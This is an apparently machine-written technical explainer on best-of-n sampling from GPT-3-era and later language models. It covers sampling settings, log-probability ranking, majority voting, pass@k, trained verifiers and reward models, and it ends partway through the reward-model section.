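# Best-of-n sampling from GPT-3-based systems, and its relation to quantilizers

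## What best-of-n sampling is

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better text from a language model without further training. A program samples n completions (texts that the model generates in response to a prompt), scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Between about 2020 and 2022, researchers used it with systems built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and got better code, mathematics and long answers than they did from a single sample. The method is older than GPT-3 and is still in use. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which use extra computation on a query.

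### How GPT-3 produces a completion

GPT-3 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens. It is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text.

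The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on everything drawn before it:

p(completion | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

So the network implicitly defines a probability for every possible text. Drawing one token at a time is mathematically equivalent to drawing a whole text according to these probabilities, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey of generation methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*.

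The same prompt yields different completions because each token is a random draw, and an early difference changes the probabilities of all later tokens. For example, Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to write a poem called "Shadows on the Way" in the style of Wallace Stevens, and printed four completions without editing or selecting them. One poem has a speaker who needs shadows to walk at all, another describes a small town where everyone's business is known, and a third opens on a road that goes nowhere.

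Temperature controls how much the draws vary. The sampling program divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the most likely token has a probability of 67% and the least likely 9% at temperature 1. These probabilities become 87% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 51% and 19% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Another setting, nucleus sampling, excludes unlikely tokens. With the value of 0.9 that Brown and colleagues chose for the poems, the program considers only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its text-completion interface, lists both settings, along with a random seed for repeating a draw, though OpenAI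 does not guarantee that the repeat will match.

One reason to sample instead of decoding greedily is that greedy text can get stuck in repetitive loops. Welleck and colleagues also give an analogy for the gap between the most probable text and typical text. If a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but one should expect a roughly even mix.

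Best-of-n sampling needs completions that differ, because if all n are the same, there is nothing to choose between. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found by trial which temperatures to use on school mathematics problems, and settled on 0 for a single attempt and 0.7 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes the average attempt worse but spreads the attempts over more approaches, and bad attempts do little harm if the selection procedure picks out a good one.

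### The algorithm

Given a prompt, a language model, a scoring rule and a number n:

1. Draw n completions independently from the model, all with the same prompt and the same sampling settings.
2. Compute the score of each completion.
3. Return the completion with the highest score and discard the rest.

The definition has barely changed since the GPT-3 years, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines the method the same way. Any sampling procedure can supply the candidates, and the scorer doesn't need access to the internals of the model that generated them. This is a large part of why the method appeals to people who can use a model only through a company's interface.

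Suppose n = 4 and the prompt is "A ticket costs £7. Maya buys four tickets and pays with a £50 note. How much change does she get?"

| Draw | Completion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 7 = 28. Maya gets £28. | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4 × 7 = 27, and 50 − 27 = 23. Maya gets £23. | 0.55 |
| 3 | 4 × 7 = 28, and 50 − 28 = 22. Maya gets £22. | 0.91 |
| 4 | 50 − 7 = 43. Maya gets £43. | 0.20 |

Best-of-4 returns draw 3, which is correct. If the program had stopped after two draws, it would have returned draw 2, a wrong answer that scored higher than draw 1. Best-of-4 would also have returned draw 2 if the scorer had failed to recognize the correct multiplication and given draw 3 a score of 0.40. Running the procedure again would give four new draws and possibly a different result, since the output of best-of-n is random.

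If the model solves this problem in a quarter of its attempts, four draws have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of including at least one correct solution. A scorer that always puts a correct solution first would therefore raise the success rate from 25% to 68%, while one that ranks at random would leave it at 25%, even though the model generates four times as many solutions.

### Scores, judges and quantiles

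A score is the number that ranks the completions, and any method can produce it. In the original GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues in effect ran best-of-5 with a score unrelated to quality. They wanted to know whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, and they worried that length would give the answer away. They took the headlines and subtitles of 25 published articles, generated five articles for each, and automatically kept the one whose word count was closest to the human article's. For the largest model, the generated and human articles both averaged 216 words.

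More elaborate systems train a second model to judge the outputs. A verifier is trained to predict whether a solution is correct, and the one Cobbe and colleagues built outputs a probability. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to predict which output people prefer, so it suits tasks such as summarising, which have no answer key.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whatever their source. Doubling or squaring every score in the table above would not change which completion it returns. A completion's quantile is therefore often more informative than its raw score. The quantile is the share of the base distribution (the distribution from which the program draws its candidates) that scores no higher than that completion. A completion at quantile 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the model would write for the same prompt.

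Quantiles also make it easy to calculate a draw's chance of winning. A draw wins only if all n − 1 others score lower. Ignoring ties, a draw at quantile 0.9 beats three others with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, while the probability for a draw at the median is 0.5³, or 12.5%. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reverses this calculation because its score measures toxicity, so the lowest score wins. The quantilizer, a 2015 proposal for picking at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, is named after quantiles.

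### Reranking and rejection sampling

Best-of-n has several names in the literature, one of which causes confusion. OpenAI treats "best-of-n", "reranking" and "rejection sampling" as synonyms in an explanation of the mathematics.

Reranking is the oldest and broadest term. Welleck and colleagues trace it to parsing and speech recognition, where a search procedure listed the most probable analyses of a sentence and a second, more careful model reordered them. Those candidates were usually the top results of a search, whereas best-of-n as defined above takes independent random draws. The calculation with quantiles works only if the draws are independent.

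"Rejection sampling" has a strict meaning in statistics that differs from best-of-n. It is a method for drawing from a target distribution q when one can draw only from another distribution p. It needs a constant M large enough that q(y) never exceeds M × p(y). As *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out, the program draws a candidate y from p and a random number between 0 and 1, and accepts y if the number is below q(y) / (M × p(y)). Otherwise it discards y and draws again. The accepted candidates follow q exactly.

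In the simplest case, the target is the model's own distribution restricted to texts that meet some requirement. The acceptance probability is then 1 for texts that meet it and 0 for the others, so the program keeps drawing until a text passes. Welleck and colleagues give the example of requiring valid JSON, a format for structured data. The requirement can also be a minimum score. With a threshold of 0.5 on Maya's tickets, rejection sampling would stop at draw 2 and return £23 without comparing it with any other draw. With a threshold of 0.95, it would reject all four draws and continue, perhaps for a very long time. Best-of-4 always stops after four draws and returns one of them, even if all four are poor.

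*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers say "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n. The paper on WebGPT, a web-browsing system built on GPT-3, labels the method "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)". The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) also puts both names in one heading, on the grounds that best-of-n rejects every draw except the top one. This fits the ordinary meaning of "rejection", but the statistical method is useful because its output follows a target distribution chosen in advance, and best-of-n lacks that property.

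"Rejection sampling" has yet another meaning in work on training models from human feedback. It often refers to scoring many completions, keeping the best, and then fine-tuning the model on them, which means training it further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and *RewardBench 2* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, both use the term this way. Unlike best-of-n, this procedure changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a paper reports results from "rejection sampling", readers therefore have to check which of these procedures the researchers ran.

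### What "beyond the base model" can mean

People sometimes describe best-of-n as taking a system beyond its base model. This is right in the sense that the returned completion can be much better, on average, than a single draw from the same model. The improvement comes from information in the score, which the model that writes the candidates need not have learned. For example, the score may come from a verifier trained on thousands of solutions marked right or wrong.

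In another sense it is wrong. Selection changes which output is returned, not the model's weights, so best-of-n can return only a text that the model might have produced anyway. Unless a setting such as nucleus sampling removes some tokens, every token has a nonzero probability at every step, so the model could produce any text that fits in its context window. The practical limit is that some texts are very improbable. If a brilliant proof has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a single draw, a hundred draws have at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of including it, and even a perfect scorer cannot select it if it isn't drawn.

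The phrase "GPT-3-based" is also ambiguous, because many of the systems it describes do not sample from the original GPT-3. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family on worked solutions to school mathematics problems before drawing candidates. The WebGPT team fine-tuned on recordings of people using a browser, since a model trained only to predict text would not produce commands in the browser's format. Even someone who called a model through OpenAI's interface might not have been using a base model. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects a common misunderstanding about two of the models available there, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained both with human feedback data, though by a slightly different method from the one in its published paper.

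The base model is the network trained only to predict text. The base distribution is the one the candidates are drawn from, and it depends on any fine-tuning, the prompt, and the temperature and other sampling settings. The fair way to measure what selection adds is to compare best-of-n with a single draw from the base distribution. A comparison with the original GPT-3 would also include the effects of fine-tuning, which can be large. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems in one attempt when fine-tuned to write out its working before answering, and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer.

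## Choosing without a trained judge: probability, agreement and tests

### The best_of setting

Ranking completions by their probability under the model takes little extra computation and no second model, because the sampling program already computes a probability for every token it draws. OpenAI built this kind of ranking into the GPT-3 API. A user who set the best_of parameter to 5 paid for five completions and saw only the top one. OpenAI's current reference page lists a default of 1 and a maximum of 20.

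The ranking uses log probabilities because the product of several hundred probabilities is too small to handle comfortably. The log probability of an event is 0 if the event is certain and more negative the less likely it is, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A program can score a completion by the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which is the log probability of the whole text, or by their mean. OpenAI's guide to log probabilities mentions both as ways to rank outputs.

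The two scores can disagree. Suppose completion A has 10 tokens, each with probability 0.5, and completion B has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.6:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 27,000 |
| Sum of log probabilities | −6.9 | −10.2 |
| Mean log probability per token | −0.69 | −0.51 |

A has the higher sum of log-probabilities, but B has the higher mean. The sum favours short completions because every extra token makes it more negative. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used program for testing language models, describes the same bias in multiple-choice tests and notes that the GPT-3 evaluations used the mean in most tasks. However, predictable padding raises the mean. Twenty tokens at probability 0.5 have a mean log-probability of −0.69. If the text then repeats itself for 40 more tokens at probability 0.95, the mean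 rises to −0.27.

According to OpenAI's documentation, best_of returns the completion with "the highest log probability per token", which means it ranks completions by the mean log probability of their tokens. Two posts on OpenAI's developer forum, *Errors in documentation of returned logprobs and best_of?* and *The Relationship between Best of, Temperature and Top P*, claim that the interface ranks by the sum instead. A help page from Omnibasis, a third party, also describes a total. None of the three shows a test, so the documentation remains the better authority, though not quite conclusive.

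In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ranked programs by the mean and by the sum of their token log probabilities. The programs were written by Codex, a GPT model that they had fine-tuned on public code. Picking the program with the highest mean beat picking at random, but picking by the sum could do slightly worse than random.

### Likely text and good text

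Andrew Mayne, who helped companies use GPT-3, thinks best_of is a terrible way to get better answers. In *Rethinking best_of in GPT-3*, he describes a call with four engineers at a large technology company who couldn't get acceptable results when classifying text. They were using the largest GPT-3 model with best_of set to 5 and a short instruction like "determine the sentiment". Mayne rewrote the prompt to include an extreme example from each end of the scale. With the new prompt, a single completion from Babbage, a much smaller GPT-3 model, did better than the original setup.

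This is one anecdote, and the prompt, the model and the number of samples all changed together. But since the smaller model did better with one sample, the prompt must have been the main obstacle. If a vague prompt makes the wrong label the most likely one, ranking by likelihood will keep returning it. Mayne's story is weaker evidence about what best_of adds when the prompt is good. Some other early users thought ranking often found the right answer to tricky questions but added little to fiction.

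Mayne also argues that anyone who wants the most likely output can lower the temperature, and a user in *The Relationship between Best of, Temperature and Top P* makes the same point. This is nearly right, but greedy decoding doesn't always find the most likely text. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4, and the most likely next token has probability 0.3 after "A" but 0.9 after "B". Greedy decoding starts with "A" and produces a text with probability 0.18. The most likely text starts with "B" and has probability 0.36, and five random samples have an 89% chance of including it.

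With enough samples, ranking by total probability returns the most probable text, which is like the all-heads sequence in the coin analogy and may be short, bland or wrong. Even when a question has one right answer, the most probable text may not contain the most probable answer. Suppose the most probable solution to the problem about Maya's tickets has a probability of 12% and gives £23, while five differently worded solutions, each with a probability of 8%, give £22. Ranking by probability would favour the £23 solution, although the model is far more likely to answer £22.

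### Agreement among samples

One remedy is to count answers instead of ranking texts. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) called their version self-consistency. The prompt contains worked examples (eight for arithmetic) so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The program samples 40 solutions, extracts each final answer, and returns the most common one.

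In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, the model must find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, and that incorrect solutions agree less often.

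Voting fits the definition of best-of-n if a completion's score is the number of candidates that share its answer. But this score also depends on the other candidates, so a completion has no fixed quantile, and the simple formula for its chance of being selected doesn't apply.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from Cobbe and colleagues, voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-001 from 14.6% to 23.4% and that of code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Wang and colleagues label both models GPT-3, but they belong to the Codex series, so these are not results for the original GPT-3. The baseline is greedy decoding, which can beat a single random sample. On a set of algebra questions, for example, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one sample. In that case, voting has to make up the loss from sampling before it improves on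 the baseline.

Wang and colleagues also tested ranking by log probability on code-davinci-001, with the same number of samples. It helped, but much less than voting did. They then tried combining the two by giving more probable solutions more weight in the vote. For PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, the results on GSM8K were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5% |
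| Vote weighted by the probability of the whole text | 59.9% |
| Vote weighted by per-token probability | 74.1% |
| Unweighted vote | 74.4% |

The per-token probabilities of different solutions were so similar that weighting by them hardly changed the vote. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model's probabilities do not separate right solutions from wrong ones well. Whole-text probabilities differ enormously, so when votes were weighted by them, a few short solutions presumably dominated the vote.

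Voting works only when the correct answer is the most common one. If just two answers occur, the chance that the correct one wins the vote depends on its share of the base distribution as follows:

| Solutions sampled | Correct answer has 60% | Correct answer has 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, taking more samples only makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. But a 40% share is enough for the correct answer if the errors are spread out. If six wrong answers have 10% each, the correct answer wins nearly every vote of 40 samples. Arithmetic errors plausibly spread out like this, whereas misreading the question can lead many solutions to the same wrong number.

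As the number of votes grows, accuracy over a whole test set approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 samples achieve most of the possible gain from voting. They also found that the percentage of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlates strongly with accuracy, so a split vote is a useful warning. A unanimous vote can still be wrong, because the samples may all contain the same mistake.

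The method needs answers that a program can compare. The four draws in the table for Maya's tickets gave £28, £23, £22 and £43, which would be a four-way tie. Essays and computer programs are harder to compare, since even two correct programs rarely match character for character. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) measures agreement more loosely, by how similar a completion is to the others. It reports a mean reciprocal rank, which gives a problem 1 point if the top-ranked program is correct, half a point if the first correct program is in second place, and so on, then averages over problems. On programs from a Codex model, ranking by the best agreement score gave 0.633, and ranking by mean log probability gave 0.604. The difference is small, and that agreement score also uses token probabilities as weights.

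### Running tests

A much better check for programs is to run them. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 new programming problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests. The original GPT-3 solved none of the problems. Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% with one sample per problem. With 100 samples, at least one program passed on 70.2% of the problems (a table in the paper gives 72.3%).

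This last figure is the coverage, or pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over the problems. Best-of-k would have this success rate with a perfect scorer. The chance that a single sample passes varies widely between problems. For three of the examples that Chen and colleagues print, it is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred samples almost certainly solve the first two and have a 39% chance of solving the third. If every problem had the average success rate of 28.8%, a hundred samples would solve practically all of them. Since nearly 30% remained unsolved, Codex's success rate on many of those problems must have been close to zero.

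The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples for each problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only incorrect programs. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 choices, of which 56 contain only incorrect programs, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. A simpler method uses the observed success rate of 0.2 to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, or about 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is too low on average.

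Coverage makes it possible to grade other selection rules by how close they come to it. Codex-S is a version of Codex with further fine-tuning on correct standalone functions. Its results on HumanEval were:

| Selection | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One sample | 37.7% |
| Highest mean log probability of 100 | 44.5% |
| Any of 100 that passes the tests | 77.5% |

On these figures, ranking by log probability gets about a sixth of the possible gain. The share rises to about a quarter if the baseline is 32.2%, the paper's figure elsewhere for one sample from Codex-S at temperature 0.8, which is the temperature used for the hundred candidates. Chen and colleagues also trained another version of Codex to describe programs in English, then chose the program for which it gave the original problem description the highest probability. This beat random selection but not mean log probability, and it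 seemed to overfit quickly.

A real user couldn't get the 77.5%, because the tests that select the program are the same tests that grade it. A second experiment is closer to practice. APPS is a collection of programming problems that come with three example tests in the problem statement and a hidden set of tests for grading. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs for each problem and kept those that passed the three visible tests:

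| Problem level | One sample | One sample that passes the visible tests | Coverage at 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.0% | 3.2% |

Three imperfect tests were therefore enough to get most of the available gain. The low coverage on the harder problems was the bigger obstacle.

With a pass-or-fail score, many candidates can tie for first. If at least one candidate passes and the selection procedure breaks ties at random, best-of-n draws from the same distribution as strict rejection sampling.

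### Ten thousand samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with far more samples, up to 10,000 per problem. Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. On competitive programming, it rose from 0.02% to 7.1% for Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

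They found that a simple curve often describes the growth, where c is the coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

log c ≈ a × k^b

Both constants are negative, so as samples increase, the logarithm rises towards zero and coverage towards 100%. A curve drawn through the two SWE-bench points above has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage at five samples, and the measured value was 29.6%. This type of curve doesn't always fit. It fits one of the tested models poorly on formal proofs, and the Pythia models solved no competitive programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

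Coverage grows this slowly because the problems vary widely in difficulty. The first samples solve the easy ones, and each further increase in k reaches problems with lower success rates. On a single problem with a success rate of 10%, by contrast, the chance of failing every time falls below 1% within 44 samples.

SWE-bench and competitive programming come with tests, so better coverage means more solved problems. Mathematics word problems lack such tests, and the extra samples hardly helped. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote, with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems solved was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

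Voting picks the most common answer. If 1% of the samples are correct, 10,000 samples contain about a hundred correct ones, but a wrong answer with a 20% share gets about two thousand votes. The extra coverage comes from problems where correct answers are rare, and voting gets those problems wrong. A trained judge could in principle find the rare correct solutions, though the one in this experiment usually didn't.

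Some of the gap may not be real, because coverage in mathematics counts any solution with the right final answer, including lucky guesses. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues checked 105 such solutions from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by hand and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but these were for the easier GSM8K problems. On MATH, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Some of that increase is probably luck, since many answers are small whole numbers that a model could guess in 10,000 attempts.

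Tests can also be wrong. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. In two cases, the official solution sorted the items of a set, and some generated programs that didn't sort them passed only when the order happened to be right. The results were similar after they removed the affected problems. In the competitive programming set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected programs that the dataset lists as correct, often because the problem allows several valid outputs and the tests accept only one. Repeated sampling can then succeed by happening to produce the output that the tests accept.

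### Confidence as a score

In 2025, researchers returned to the model's own probabilities, with better ways of using them to choose a response. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) first tested mean log probability, the score that best_of is documented to use. On a Llama model's solutions to MATH problems, this score didn't clearly separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, and it tended to favour responses that contained no answer.

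Their alternative, self-certainty, uses the whole distribution at each step, not only the token the program drew. It measures how far that distribution is from one in which every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the certainty at one step is the average of −log(V × p) over all tokens, where p is each token's probability. A completion's score is the mean over its steps. For a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 25% each give a certainty of 0, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 2.1.

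Self-certainty alone did worse than voting on mathematics problems with clear final answers, so Kang and colleagues combined the two. They rank the N solutions by self-certainty and give the solution at rank r a vote of (N − r + 1)^p, where p is a setting chosen by trial. With five solutions and p = 1, the votes are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the two most certain solutions agree on one answer and the other three agree on another, the first answer wins by 9 to 6, even though it would lose an ordinary vote. At p = 0 the method is ordinary voting, and as p grows it approaches picking the most certain solution. They report that the combination consistently beat ordinary voting on their reasoning tasks. For open-ended tasks, where voting isn't possible, self-certainty alone beat greedy decoding.

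Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, thought that an average over a long solution could hide the one place where the reasoning broke down. Their method, DeepConf, also measures how peaked the distribution is at each step, but scores a solution by its least confident stretches or by its last 2,048 tokens. It can then discard the low-scoring solutions before a weighted vote. They drew 512 solutions per problem for recent contest questions. The last two columns below use confidence in the final tokens, with votes from the top 90% or the top 10% of solutions:

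| Model and contest | One solution | Plain vote | Top 90% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |

The filter that produced the headline 99.9% lowered the same model's score on the other contest. Each contest has 30 problems, so both changes amount to about one problem. The gain for DeepSeek-8B is larger, at more than four problems. Weighting the votes by average confidence without discarding any made almost no difference in these cases, much as Wang and colleagues had found with PaLM, so the gains and the loss came mainly from the filter. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of very confident solutions may share a mistake. Researchers also have some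 freedom to choose the score after the fact. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), which uses DeepConf as a baseline, computes five versions of its confidence score.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared the probability of whole completions with their correctness across six benchmarks and several families of open models. Across different problems in the same dataset, more probable completions were often more likely to be correct, which is useful for deciding which problems to trust a model on. But best-of-n has to choose between completions for the same prompt, and there Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relationship. The correlation was stronger where the model was already accurate. These differences explain why evidence on confidence can look so mixed. The result counts against treating likelihood as a general substitute for a judge,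 but it does not rule out DeepConf's gains, because the models had at most about 8 billion parameters and the study used total probability, not the per-token mean or a score like self-certainty.

*Large Language Monkeys* reports a large gap between coverage and selection, but it tested 2024 models, and the gap depends on how often the model is right. GPT-OSS-120B solves 91.8% of AIME problems in one attempt and 97.0% with a plain vote, so even a perfect scorer could add at most three more points. Reinforcement learning can also change coverage, sometimes lowering it at large n. On problems so hard that only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a stronger model has the same problem Llama had on MATH. The correct solution may be among the samples, but a vote will miss it, and a confidence filter will find it only if the model is unusually confident when it is right.

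## Choosing with a trained judge: mathematics, summaries and web answers

### Training a verifier

A trained judge can find rare correct solutions that a vote would miss, but researchers need examples of good and bad work to train one. These are easy to get in school mathematics, because a program can mark any number of attempts against an answer key.

Cobbe and colleagues created GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Contractors wrote the problems and solved them in ordinary English. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. When contractors re-solved a subset of the checked problems, they still disagreed about 1.7% of them, so even a perfect solver might score a little under 100%.

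The training has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model from the GPT-3 family on the training problems and their solutions for two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator at temperature 0.7, which makes about 750,000 solutions.
3. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
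4. Train a second model, the verifier, for one epoch to predict the labels.

The generator is fine-tuned for only two epochs because longer fine-tuning makes its samples too similar. As training went on, the model's single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

The verifier is also a language model, and it starts from the generator's weights. Cobbe and colleagues set aside one token in the vocabulary for the verdict and rescale that token's logit to get the score. Training minimises the squared difference between the score and the label:

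loss = (score − label)²

Suppose the verifier can't distinguish between ten solutions, three of which are correct. Scoring all ten at 0 gives an average loss of 0.30, scoring them at 0.5 gives 0.25, and scoring them at 0.3 gives 0.21, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the score towards the probability that a solution is correct.

By default, the verifier scores a solution after every token, and each score is trained to predict the label of the finished solution. Two of the four completions about Maya's tickets begin "4 × 7 =". One continues with 27 and ends at £23, so its target is 0 at every token. The other continues with 28 and ends at £22, so its target is 1 at every token. After "4 × 7 =", the best possible score is the fraction of solutions with this opening that reach the correct answer, and after "27" it is close to 0.

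Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier that gives a single score at the end of each solution. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token verifier finished ahead. They suspect that scoring every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning rather than memorise answers. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, brought the single-score verifier to a similar level, so much of the token-by-token verifier's advantage probably came from resisting overfitting.

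Checking only the final answer can also mislabel a solution. In "4 × 7 = 27, and 50 − 27 = 22", two mistakes cancel out, so the solution is labeled correct. The verifier can sometimes do better than its labels. In one example that Cobbe and colleagues chose to print, it gave a low score to a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In another, the score fell as the solution went on, and the verifier rejected the solution after it gave the total spent as $64 instead of $88.

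### What the verifier added

The baseline was a fine-tuned model that answered each test problem once, while the system with a verifier used best-of-100. When Cobbe and colleagues used the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter model without one. Selection therefore improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. A naive extrapolation of the fine-tuning results suggested that a model without a verifier would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

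Training the verifier required no new human-written problems or solutions. The additional information came from marking the generator's own attempts against an answer key the researchers already had. Fine-tuning on worked solutions uses only correct work, while the verifier's training data also contain hundreds of thousands of labelled attempts, including the mistakes this generator tends to make.

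The thirtyfold figure is a ratio of model sizes, not of computation. If solutions have similar lengths and computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, writing 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as writing one with the large model. Scoring them with the verifier takes more.

Verification didn't help when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues believe the verifiers were overfitting to the correct answers before they learned to recognize sound reasoning. Larger verifiers needed fewer training problems before they began to help.

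One printed problem asks how much food a kennel needs for a week if three German Shepherds eat 5 kilograms each per day and two bulldogs eat 3 kilograms each. Without verifiers, the small model answered 49 and the large model 56, neither accounting correctly for the number of dogs. With verifiers, both systems correctly answered 147. In another problem, Bob splits $27,000 between three schools and can buy 100 books for $500. The correct answer is 1,800 books per school, but the systems with verifiers returned 18 and 162. Wrong answers like these don't show whether the hundred candidates included a correct one.

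Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the two models separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Verifiers much smaller than the generator still helped a lot, so they suggested that a verifier may often rely on rough cues about what a correct solution looks like instead of checking it thoroughly.

### When more samples make the answers worse

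If the verifier relies on rough cues, a large enough pool of samples will include wrong solutions that have those cues. For the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the number of samples grew to 400 and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 samples in most experiments because this gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

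Suppose that, on some problem, one sample in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any correct solution. The chance of drawing at least one such sample is 10% with 100 samples, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200. If the generator often solves the problem, the first 100 samples almost certainly include a correct solution, so later ones mostly add risk. On a hard problem, later samples may include the first correct solution. Accuracy over a whole test set depends on the balance between these two kinds of problem. The same trade-off arises with other imperfect scores.

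Cobbe and colleagues improved the results by taking a vote on the final answer among the highest-scoring solutions. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30, roughly the top 1%, with 3,200 samples. A wrong solution that the verifier scores highly gets only one vote, so it wins only if others reach the same answer. The main weakness of ordinary voting is that a common mistake can win, and this method prevents that if the verifier gives the mistake low scores.

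### Training a reward model

For summaries and long explanations, researchers ask people to compare two outputs. Comparisons avoid the problem that one person's 6 out of 10 may be another person's 8. A reward model gives each output a score r, and a formula converts the difference between two scores into a predicted preference:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. If the person did prefer A, the loss for that comparison is:

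loss = −log P(a person prefers A to B)

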